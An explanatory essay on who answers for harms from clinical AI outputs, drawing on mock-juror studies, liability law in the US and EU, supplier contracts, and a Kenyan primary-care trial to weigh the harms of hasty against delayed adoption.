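# Human oversight of AI in patient care, with the care provider's responsibility and the pace of adoption

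## Settling who answers for an AI output

Hospitals and clinics use AI to read scans, estimate patients' risks and draft notes and messages, usually with a clinician checking the output. When people ask who is responsible for an AI output that harms a patient, they may mean legal liability, ethical responsibility or reputational damage. Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty, which a court or regulator can enforce. Ethical responsibility rests on whoever could and should have prevented the harm, whatever a court decides. Reputational damage is the loss of trust, patients and referrals that follows when the public blames someone, fairly or not.

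Legal liability, ethical fault and damage to reputation often fall on different parties. In an invented case, the developer of a sepsis alarm changes the alert threshold in a routine update and tells none of its customers. A doctor on a night shift sees no alert and sends a patient to an ordinary ward, and the patient dies. The family sues the doctor and the hospital, because those are the people it dealt with, and the hospital's insurer settles. Most of the ethical fault lies with the developer, who made a change that nobody at the bedside could have noticed, but the newspapers name the hospital. A care provider that thought only about its insurance before launch has prepared for the legal claim but not for the other two problems.

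### Why the care provider answers first

The common position is that responsibility stays with the people who treat the patient. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found thirteen papers that left responsibility with the clinician, even where AI improves performance. The argument has four premises: the care provider owes the patient a duty of care, the provider chose and set up the tool, the output reaches the patient under the provider's name, and software can neither explain itself nor make amends. All four are roughly true, but "care provider" can mean a hospital or an individual clinician, and some premises fit one much better than the other.

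The duty of care is the firmest basis for deciding who answers for an AI output. A clinic that takes on a patient owes that patient reasonable care, whatever tools it uses. But reasonable clinicians are sometimes wrong. AJMC (2026) describes the American test in radiology as a comparison with a "reasonably prudent radiologist under similar circumstances". If such a radiologist would also have accepted a faulty AI output, no one has breached the duty, so a patient harmed by that output can bring a claim against the clinic but may not win it.

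Hospitals mostly choose and configure the tool, and a clinician may find new software on the ultrasound machine without having had any part in choosing it. Primary care can be different. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, points out that generative AI there is often general-purpose and unregulated, and a family doctor who decides independently to use a chatbot has made the whole choice. Hospitals can also lose control of the choice over time. *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that regulators designed the existing frameworks for static devices, while some models may change after deployment. A hospital with no right to refuse an update may end up running a tool it did not really choose.

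When something goes wrong with an AI output issued under a hospital's name, the hospital has good reason to respond, because the patient has no dealings with the developer and may never learn who it is. But the hospital's name on the output is weak evidence that the hospital was at fault.

Clinicians and others in the focus groups of *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* drew the usual contrast that a clinician remains accountable and an AI output does not, though some doubted that human decisions are any more transparent. Their doubt was reasonable, since anyone can trace the logic of a simple rule-based system. For opaque models, developers can add a second program that generates explanations, but Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, warn that such an explanation only approximates what the model did and can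 mislead. Software also cannot make amends, because it has no money, no licence to lose and no standing to apologise. A developer has money and can also repair the fault. The software therefore cannot be the party that answers for an output, but the hospital and the developer both remain candidates.

The care organisation has to answer to the patient first and cannot send the patient to argue with a software company. This is a narrower conclusion than people usually draw. The argument does not establish that the clinician who accepted the AI output should bear the loss, or that the hospital should ultimately bear all of it.

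### The thyroid nodule

Toro-Tobon's BMJ article opens with a case that shows what the clinician stands to lose. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

If the endocrinologist accepts the flag and the tool is right, the patient gets an early diagnosis. If the tool is wrong, the patient goes through a needle biopsy, the wait for the result and perhaps further treatment for a cyst. The endocrinologist's obvious defence is that the software called the nodule suspicious, but a patient with a complication could still ask why the doctor abandoned a correct reading.

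Now suppose the endocrinologist overrides the software's recommendation to do a biopsy. The endocrinologist immediately has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing the procedure. If the override is right, the patient avoids an unnecessary biopsy and nobody hears about it. If it is wrong, the patient's cancer is diagnosed late, and the file shows that the doctor dismissed a correct recommendation.

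Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a tool flags 100 nodules for biopsy, the endocrinologist disagrees each time, and the endocrinologist is right about 95 of them. Suppose also that one unnecessary biopsy in 1,000 leads to a legal claim, compared with one missed cancer in five. Accepting every flag produces 95 unnecessary biopsies and about 0.1 expected claims. Overriding every flag produces five missed cancers and one expected claim. A clinician who considers only personal liability will accept the flags, because overriding them produces roughly ten times as many expected claims. On these assumptions, accepting remains safer for the clinician until the tool is right in fewer than about one disagreement in 200. This calculation leaves out how often biopsies hurt people and how much a delay worsens the outlook for this cancer, which are what the patient cares about.

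The claim rates are made up, but psychiatrists have reported similar behaviour. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, cite a national survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively under medicolegal pressure. The survey was not about AI, but it suggests that fear of a claim changes decisions about admission or discharge before anyone files one. An AI flag in the record gives that fear a specific focus.

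### What mock jurors punish

Too few negligence cases involving medical AI have reached judgment to show whether the asymmetry is real or doctors imagine it. Researchers have instead given hypothetical cases to members of the public.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with two lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality, after which treatment came late and the patient died. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports how opinions of the brain bleed case changed with the AI's role, although the radiologist's mistake stayed the same. Just over 56% of participants sided with the plaintiff when no AI was involved, compared with half when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found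 it.

When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, support for the plaintiff fell from a half to a third among participants who also learned the AI's false omission rate. This is the share of scans the AI calls clear that actually contain the abnormality. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI is nearly infallible until told otherwise. For the thyroid tool, the useful number would be the share of its alarms that are false. In the invented example, that share is 95 in 100 for nodules where the doctor disagrees. A hospital that has measured this share on its own patients can give it to clinicians as a reason to override the tool, and can later present it to a court.

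Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the team's next experiment, which varied the radiologist's workflow. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI result. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

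The patient's outcome was identical in both versions, so the 22 points measure how careful the radiologist seemed. The design also can't separate two explanations, since the double reader both looked more often and formed an opinion before the AI could influence it. AJMC reported that nobody yet knows whether double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too. Still, 53% is a majority. Grayson Baird, a co-author, concluded, as the nodule example suggests, that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo extra scans and follow-up as a result.

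A larger study looked at treatment advice and found something milder. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, told participants about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's usual AI system about the dose of chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The researchers collected the answers in 2023 and 2024 and included German physicians because German courts lean heavily on court-appointed medical experts, where American courts leave the decision to lay jurors. These are the mean ratings from Tacconelli and colleagues:

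| Participants | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (1,202) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults (1,358) | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians (248) | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The article prints 60.07 for one of the physicians' ratings, on a scale that stops at 7; 6.07 fits the rest of its figures.)

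Doctors who rejected standard advice were rated lower than those who accepted it in every group. The penalty was modest, from half a point to about 0.7 of a point, and even the lowest mean was above the middle of the scale. When the advice was nonstandard, Tacconelli and colleagues call accepting and rejecting it statistically equivalent. But they counted ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, which is more than the penalty for rejecting standard advice among US adults (about 0.44 of a standard deviation, calculated from their means). For the German physicians, the data are compatible with a preference for accepting of up to 0.67 of a point. "No large difference" would be a fairer reading. The pattern seems stable, since Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, found it with the same story in the United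 States in March 2020.

None of this fully applies to the thyroid case, because everyone in the chemotherapy story knows which dose is standard. Standard care may well be to leave a cyst alone but investigate a suspicious nodule, so the doctor and the tool disagree about which standard applies. The radiology cases are harsher and match the thyroid case more closely.

### How the public judges the hospital

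Jurors judge a named doctor, whereas the public mostly judges the institution. The evidence on the public comes from two experiments, with 299 and 602 participants, that Choi, Kim and colleagues published in *npj Digital Public Health* in 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes both. In the first, participants read about a patient injury caused by an AI, a human doctor or both. They held the hospital more responsible, and were more inclined to take legal action, when AI was involved than when the doctor had acted alone.

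The second experiment varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. Under autonomous collaboration, the AI did the main task with limited oversight from the doctor. Under sequential collaboration, the AI produced an output and the doctor then reviewed it or built on it. Under interactive collaboration, the doctor made an independent assessment and worked the AI's input into it. Only the interactive arrangement, in which the doctor was most involved, lowered the hospital's share of the blame and the stated likelihood of a complaint.

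This should concern hospitals, because most of them mean sequential review when they refer to a human in the loop (a person who checks each AI output before it affects care), and on this evidence it does little to reduce blame. The Penn State result supports the same conclusion. The radiologist who looked at the scan only after the AI had produced its result is close to the sequential arrangement, and the one who first read the scan independently is close to the interactive one. The two studies had different researchers, questions and scenarios, so their agreement adds some weight to the finding.

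People's intentions after reading a story are a weak guide to what they would do after an injury. *Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care* covers 988 people in Britain who reported harm from National Health Service care or from lack of access to it. Of these, 17.0% made a formal complaint, 4.8% contacted a solicitor and 2.1% made a legal claim for compensation, while 67.1% talked to friends and family about the harm and 9.4% posted about it on social media. If harm involving AI follows the same pattern, a hospital will face damage to its reputation far more often than legal action.

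The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. This is reasonable if a hospital's doctors form their own view first. If they only sign off quickly on the AI's output, the hospital is misleading its patients, and the public will probably find out when the first serious case reaches the press.

### Blame without control

So far the evidence describes how people do assign blame. The main objection to the usual arrangement concerns whether they should.

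The best-known version of this idea comes from a 2019 paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish on what she called "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Drawing on accidents in aviation and nuclear power, Elish argued that in complex automated systems the nearest human operator takes the blame, even when the operator had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Giorgetti and colleagues use a related term from Elish and Tim Hwang, the "liability sponge".

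Giorgetti and colleagues also describe how a hospital could, without meaning any harm, make doctors answerable for AI outputs they have little time to check. The hospital buys a decision-support system, for sepsis or for planning cancer treatment, that research has found to be faster and more accurate than its doctors. Instead of assessing each patient in full, the doctors now validate or flag what the system suggests. Checking takes less time than assessing, so the hospital gives every doctor more patients. Because each check has to be quick, the model is opaque, and the system is usually right, most doctors will end up accepting whatever it suggests. When a wrong output gets through, it has the signature of the doctor who validated it.

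The objection is that blame is fair only where a person had some control, and this doctor had very little. The doctor couldn't inspect or change the model and, with that many patients, couldn't realistically check its output. The clinic designed the workflow and the developer designed the system. Naming the doctor as the safeguard is not only unfair but also takes pressure off the people who could repair the fault. Toro-Tobon argues that the clinician in the loop is shifting responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, calls this kind of oversight symbolic. Giorgetti and colleagues add that even where several defendants share liability, the human can end up with a share out of proportion to their role.

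This seems right about the clinic in the example but less convincing as a claim about every reviewer. The endocrinologist has an ultrasound image and can scan the nodule again, ask a colleague or talk it through with the patient. A doctor who receives a deterioration score computed from hundreds of entries in a record has no equivalent of the image. How much control a reviewer has depends on the tool and the shift. A decent test is whether the reviewer has the knowledge, time, authority and practical means to change the outcome. It makes little sense to blame a reviewer who lacks them, even if the job description makes that person responsible.

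The standard approach is to divide responsibility by what each party controls. Madeira and colleagues propose this for psychiatry, and also consider what each party could have prevented. Developers would answer for design, validation, documentation and foreseeable misuse. Care organisations would answer for procurement, training, workflow, local validation and monitoring, and clinicians for their judgment about individual patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* proposes much the same division, adds cybersecurity and control of updates to the developer's share, and says the parties must agree on the division before deployment.

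In the thyroid nodule case, did the developer know that the tool tends to mistake cysts for tumours, and did it tell its customers? Did the clinic show the flag before the endocrinologist had formed a view, and how many minutes did it allow for a disagreement? Did the endocrinologist look at the nodule again and write down a reason? Madeira and colleagues expect mixed fault to be common, and here the developer, the clinic and the endocrinologist could easily all share it.

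Dividing responsibility by control also has a weakness, because the shares may not add up to a whole. Everyone involved can point to somebody else's part, and an injured patient is the person least able to work out whose part failed. A physician whom British researchers interviewed for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" The sensible way to combine the two positions is for the hospital alone to answer to the patient, explain what happened and compensate them, then recover from the developer whatever share the developer's control justifies. The hospital should not discipline a clinician for failing at a check that nobody could have performed. This arrangement matters even more where the AI acts before any review, since no clinician is present at the decision to take the blame.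 The state of Utah, for example, has started a pilot that is meant to let an AI renew prescriptions in this way.

### The law as it stands

Courts do not yet have a neat way to divide responsibility for an AI output. In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the injury by doing so, usually before a jury that hears competing experts. German law requires the same elements, but the judge takes a more active part and the opinion of the court's own expert often decides the case. Neither country needed a new rule to apply these requirements to AI. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* describes how liability may fall on the physician, who makes the final decision and is supposed to verify the output, on a health organisation that deploys an untested tool or fails to train its staff,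 and on the developer if the system is flawed.

Claims against a developer would normally go through product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective. In the United States, product liability is largely state law, and its treatment of stand-alone software still varies. Physicians there also answer to the state medical boards, which control their licences. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The advice does not bind the boards, but they are unlikely to be sympathetic to a physician who says the software made the decision.

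Avoiding AI altogether may not remain a safe choice for doctors either. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated tool is so established and accessible that a professional could reasonably be expected to consider it. After that point, a doctor who ignored the tool would have to explain why.

The European Union has more law on preventing harm from AI than on compensating people for it. Its AI Act imposes duties, including human oversight, on developers and on organisations that use high-risk systems, but it does not create a compensation scheme for injured patients. The main high-risk duties will also take effect later than many hospitals had planned for. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had moved them to December 2027 and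 August 2028. A hospital that complies with the Act can still be sued. Madeira and colleagues write that compliance may inform a court's view of whether care was reasonable without determining it.

The revised Product Liability Directive changes more for patients. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, so tools already in use stay under the older rules. It applies strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) to software and AI-enabled products, and it counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. The patient still has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but Madeira and colleagues describe several ways the directive makes this easier. Once a patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence.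 If the defendant does not disclose it, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume the defect. It may also presume causation when the established defect is of a kind likely to have caused the damage.

All of that applies only to defective products. It doesn't cover a sound tool used in a badly run clinic, and it covers the case of Giorgetti and colleagues' overloaded doctor only if the tool was also defective. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but listed it for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients with fault-based claims depend on their own country's malpractice law. If a tool and a doctor both contributed to a patient's injury, a European hospital could thus be dealing with a developer under strict liability and its own doctors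 under national negligence rules.

### What a contract can shift

A contract between a hospital and a developer can shift financial losses from one to the other. An indemnity is a promise by one side to cover the other's losses, for instance when a patient sues over a software defect. A liability cap limits how much that side must pay. In an invented example, a hospital settles a case for $2 million over a defect that was entirely the developer's fault, but the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees of $150,000. The hospital bears the remaining $1.85 million. If the developer is a young company with no insurance, the hospital may recover less than the cap. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, device manufacturers often disclaim liability that clinicians still carry, so a hospital that signs the standard terms without reading them has probably accepted such a disclaimer.

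Patients are not party to the contract between a hospital and a supplier, and no clause in it can cancel the hospital's duty of care, prevent a medical board from hearing a complaint or ensure that newspapers name the supplier instead of the hospital. In the European Union, a developer also can't use its terms to exclude its liability to an injured person under the new directive. Clinicians are usually absent from the negotiation too. If an indemnity names only the hospital, an individual doctor, particularly one who isn't an employee, may have to rely on personal insurance, so it is worth asking whom the indemnity covers before the tool goes live.

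Hospitals tend to bargain hardest over indemnities, but a contract can also give them some control over the system, which may be more useful. The hospital can require error rates for patients like its own, which would help clinicians decide when to override the AI and, based on the mock-jury evidence, might help in court. It can also ask for logs that show what the clinician saw and when, the right to set the alert threshold, and a commitment that the developer will report faults found at other hospitals. In the sepsis case, the patient might have survived if the contract had required notice of every update and let the hospital postpone it until someone had tested it.

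## Weighing the harm of haste against the harm of delay

The right to postpone an update only helps a hospital that is willing to wait, and many hospitals feel they can't. Most writing on clinical AI (machine-learning software whose output can affect a patient's care) puts safety and trust ahead of speed. That is usually right, but waiting also harms some patients, and a care provider that defends a delay should be able to estimate how many.

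### Where the pressure comes from

Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports that 75% of 120 US health systems surveyed now use at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. Eliciting Insights, the market research firm that ran the survey, attributes this to workforce constraints and financial pressure. Staff shortages are far worse in poorer countries. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

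*Leveraging AI to reduce operational healthcare costs* cites an estimate that wider adoption of AI could save US healthcare $200 billion to $360 billion a year, or about 4% to 7% of the country's 2023 health spending. Individual hospitals have less room to wait for savings, as average US hospital margins fell from 7.0% in 2019 to 2.1% in 2024, according to Qventus' *Beyond the pilot* (2026). Qventus, which sells AI to hospitals, surveyed more than 60 senior hospital technology leaders. Of these, 74% said they needed a return within a year to justify an AI investment, though 38% did not expect one for at least 13 months.

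In the same survey, 94% said that delay would put their organisation at a competitive disadvantage. A company that sells AI has an interest in publishing that number, but the worry isn't new. *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* cites earlier studies of MRI scanners and electronic records as examples of how competition can encourage hospitals to invest. BenefitsPRO's *Nearly 50% of health systems lack operational readiness for AI* (2026) repeats a warning that leaders without a strategy may fall behind competitors, though its headline suggests a reason to wait.

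Developers apply pressure partly through the electronic record, which a hospital can't easily replace. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* found that 31.5% of hospitals already used generative AI inside their record system in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Hospitals that evaluated their older predictive tools less thoroughly were more likely to be early adopters. The researchers suspect that adoption depends more on a hospital's record developer and its money to buy tools than on its ability to check them. Other developers benefit from impatience with the record companies. When Qventus asked leaders to choose between waiting 18 months for their record developer's version and installing a proven outside product in three months, only 22% would wait, down from 52% on a similar question a year earlier.

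Governments are also pushing for faster adoption. In December 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked the public how it could use regulation, payment and research funding to speed up the adoption of AI in clinical care. The request mentions patient safety, but Rosenstein's *HHS Requests Information on Accelerating the Adoption of AI for Clinical Care* quotes its stated aim as a "forward-leaning, industry-supportive, and secure approach". In China, *Evolving Perceptions and Attitudes to Adopting Generative AI in Professional Settings*, based on repeated interviews with senior hospital leaders, describes government policy and competition as driving rapid digital change.

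When a shortage leaves patients unseen, those patients would probably accept it as a reason to adopt AI quickly. Falling behind a competitor mostly hurts the hospital. Both pressures lead to less checking, however. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), based on a survey of more than two dozen health system leaders, describes rapid adoption alongside significant gaps in validation and testing. In the Qventus survey, 55% of respondents said that at least some of their AI projects already ran with limited staff oversight.

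### Why safety usually comes first

The usual case for caution rests on three claims about how AI differs from an ordinary clinician, some better supported than others: its faults repeat, patients can't check it, and lost trust is hard to win back.

A doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients, but a faulty model can affect every similar patient at every site that uses it, because the sites run the same software. Some direct evidence comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), in which physicians reviewed 1,469 records from clinics in Kenya that used a language model in 2024. They found invented content in 3.4% of consultations, most often a wrongly expanded acronym or an incorrect drug name. A busy network would see these kinds of mistake again and again. But repetition also makes a fault easier to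 find, and one repair can remove it everywhere, whereas doctors' habits have to be corrected separately. The danger is greatest before anyone notices the fault, which is a reason to check for faults early and often.

Reasonable evidence suggests that patients can't check an AI's output. In the Kenyan trial described below, patients never saw the AI's screen and were equally satisfied whether or not their clinician used it, although expert reviewers could see a difference in the notes. A patient who tried to look up the evidence would often find little. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites an examination of 903 AI devices on the US regulator's list. Public summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them, but only 41 of those studies were prospective and 12 randomised. Some developers may have done better studies without publishing them.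 Patients can't check most of what a human doctor does either, which is a reason for someone competent to check any treatment, whether or not it involves AI.

The claim that lost trust is slow to recover rests on argument and cautionary cases. Liu and Liu discuss two from England: care.data, a plan to pool patients' medical records, and the Royal Free hospital's data-sharing with the AI company DeepMind. Both ran into trouble over transparency, even though care.data's backers claimed a public benefit. The cases make it plausible that a care provider can lose public support over a useful project. They don't measure how long trust takes to return, or whether a fault in one hospital's tool makes patients suspicious of the next hospital's. It seems sensible to treat slow recovery as a serious risk, without attaching a number to it. (Surveys of how much patients trust AI now are a separate matter.)

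### Why delay also harms people

The opposing case begins with the care patients get today. In their paper on the trial, Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system, so these deaths reflect failures of care rather than lack of access.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied conditions closer to daily practice at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model first released in 2024, to check the record while a clinician worked and flag possible errors. The researchers compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Independent physicians who rated a selection of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer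 treatment errors where clinicians had the tool. The researchers report one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 or so visits, which implies that roughly a third of visits without the tool contained one. At that rate, clinicians without the tool made about 55 avoidable diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits.

Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Most errors in a note never injure anyone. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool, so a hospital that installs the same software in a hurry without encouraging its use may benefit less.

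Delaying adoption can leave patients with worse AI rather than no AI. In TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University points out that patients are adopting chatbots faster than health systems are, and using them for medical advice. A hospital that takes two years to approve a patient-facing assistant leaves its patients, in the meantime, with tools that nobody at the hospital has vetted.

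The law may also come to recognise the harm of delay, if doctors have to justify ignoring an established tool. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* says any such duty would have limits, since many tools perform unreliably in real hospitals. It also reports that the NHS has identified 29 compliance steps for deploying AI, of which 20 are legally necessary. The other nine may be worth doing, but someone should be able to explain what problems each one catches.

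All of this depends on the tool helping patients. The case for urgency is stronger in mammography, where large randomised trials have tested AI, than in most other uses. There is less evidence for AI that gives clinicians general advice.

### The primary-care trial in Kenya

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested the same AI Consult tool, again with GPT-4o, at Penda's 16 clinics. It is one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI changes patient outcomes. Most earlier work measured clinicians' performance on written cases. Newer models may do better, and the researchers describe the results as a benchmark for their time.

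Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide most of the care at Penda. The researchers randomised 103 of them, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. They assigned each officer to one group because an officer who switched between the two would carry lessons from the AI into visits without it. The trial was pragmatic, meaning it ran under ordinary conditions, and the officers were free to ignore the advice. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

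Research assistants telephoned after 3 and 14 days, without knowing which group a patient was in. A panel of family physicians then decided which patients had experienced a treatment failure. Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimate was about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Uneven enrolment may explain the reversal, because one large clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other. The adjustment was appropriate, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment, and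 could still be zero, is weak evidence that delay leads to deaths. The researchers also designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it was too small to reliably detect a smaller reduction.

The documented quality of care clearly improved. Reviewers of 2,000 records were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, while running the model cost $0.04, excluding installation, training and support. Some of the potential benefit may have been lost because officers often didn't follow the advice. The panel examined 1,000 outputs behind red alerts, the most serious kind, and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed fewer than 20% in full, and the panel thought 72% of their decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

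The independent review attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths) to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but say in the discussion that the trial was not large enough to detect rare severe harms. Even if the reviewers would have recognised every harm the AI caused, finding no related events among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as roughly 0.6 per 1,000. At that rate, serious harm could in theory happen about four times a week at Penda, which has more than 1,000 visits a day. There is no sign that it does, but the possibility isn't far-fetched, because about 4% of the red-alert outputs were to some degree unsafe or inappropriate.

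Bilal Mateen, the senior author, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. His colleague Alastair Denniston said that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up anyway, so clinicians' better reasoning may change few outcomes. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. If every clinic waited for that trial, many patients who might benefit from the tool would go without it, but a clinic that adopts it now has no proof that its patients will be better off.

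### Putting numbers on a delay

In a hypothetical example, a clinic sees 2,000 patients a month and is considering a tool that prevents 4 missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients and causes 1 harm per 1,000. Delaying the tool by three months would affect 6,000 patients, leading to 24 more missed diagnoses and 6 fewer harms from the tool. The delay would leave patients worse off, with 18 more bad outcomes overall.

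If the developer's estimate of harm is too low and the true rate is 10 per 1,000, launching would cause 60 harms in the same three months.

| True harm rate | Misses prevented by launching now | Harms caused by launching now | Net effect over three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 | 24 | 6 | 18 fewer bad outcomes |
| 10 per 1,000 | 24 | 60 | 36 more bad outcomes |

The clinic doesn't know which row applies to it. If only these three months mattered, it should wait when it thinks the chance of the higher rate is above one in three, because at one in three, a two-thirds chance of gaining 18 balances a one-third chance of losing 36.

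The decision usually affects more than three months of care. The clinic might otherwise launch today and use the tool for two years without ever measuring harm, whereas a three-month check before launch would show the true rate and let it reject a bad tool. If the tool is good, checking first results in 18 more bad outcomes. If it is bad, checking avoids a net 288 (12 a month for 24 months). Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of the higher rate is above about one in 17. But if careful monitoring after launch would show the rate just as fast, and the clinic would withdraw a bad tool, the threshold goes back to one in three. A clinic that waits three months without investigating learns nothing from the delay.

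The check also need not take three months. The clinic could run a silent trial, in which the tool works on live patients' data but clinicians don't see its output, and reviewers count the outputs that would have caused harm. Among 1,000 patients, or two weeks' work, they should find about one if the lower rate is true and ten if the higher rate is. If the clinic treats five or more as a sign of the higher rate, it will be wrong less than 1% of the time when the lower rate is true and about 3% of the time when the higher rate is. At the lower rate, a two-week delay forgoes four prevented misses and avoids one harm, a small loss for that much information. Telling 3 harms per 1,000 from 5 would take more than five months, but a mistake there matters much less, since the tool would do only slightly more good than harm or slightly more harm than good. A silent trial can't show how clinicians would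 react to the advice, so its count is only an estimate of real harm.

Penda's experience suggests that the measured rate of harm also depends heavily on who reviews the cases. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own quality team audited 100 random cases from the first version of AI Consult, in 2024, and found no unsafe advice. In the record review by Agweyu and colleagues, physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of cases from July to September of that year. If that had been the true rate in the audit, the chance of finding none would have been well under one in 1,000. The two groups probably used different standards, or the tool or its use had changed. A clinic that relied on the audit would have used the wrong row of the table for its harm rate.

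The same review provides real figures to compare with the invented ratio of four benefits to one harm. Harmful recommendations reached the final record in 67 of 1,469 consultations, or about 46 per 1,000. The tool's advice led clinicians to remove a risk completely from their own notes in 118, or about 80 per 1,000. The ratio of benefit to harm is therefore less than two to one, although these are risks in a document, and many would never have hurt the patient. Penda has since rebuilt the tool, so these results describe an earlier version.

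The calculation so far treats a missed diagnosis and a harm as equally bad, but they rarely are. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, about an AI tool for screening colon biopsies, criticises reporting performance in purely statistical terms without considering how errors affect patients. In the invented clinic, if one harm is as bad as five missed diagnoses, the 6 harms outweigh the 24 misses and waiting is right even at the lower rate. That weighting could be right if the tool mostly catches mild infections and occasionally recommends a dangerous drug. If it catches cancers and its harms are unnecessary blood tests, even the higher rate might be acceptable. Some people would also give more weight to a harm the clinic causes than to one it fails to prevent. That view is defensible, but a clinic that holds it should choose the weight before it sees the results.

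### When to wait and when to go ahead

Safety should override speed when there is a realistic chance that a tool does more harm than good and a check could show whether it does. For the invented clinic, a one-in-17 chance of net harm was enough to justify three months of checking, and few hospitals buying a new tool could honestly claim a lower risk. The case for waiting is stronger if the harm would be permanent, or if the tool mainly benefits the hospital's finances. Liu and Liu propose that scrutiny should increase with the clinical consequences, the number of people affected, how hard the decision is to reverse and how little real choice patients have. A tool that reorders a whole hospital's waiting list warrants close scrutiny on the last three criteria, even though it never diagnoses anyone. Note-taking software that patients can decline needs less scrutiny before launch, provided that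 someone corrects the notes.

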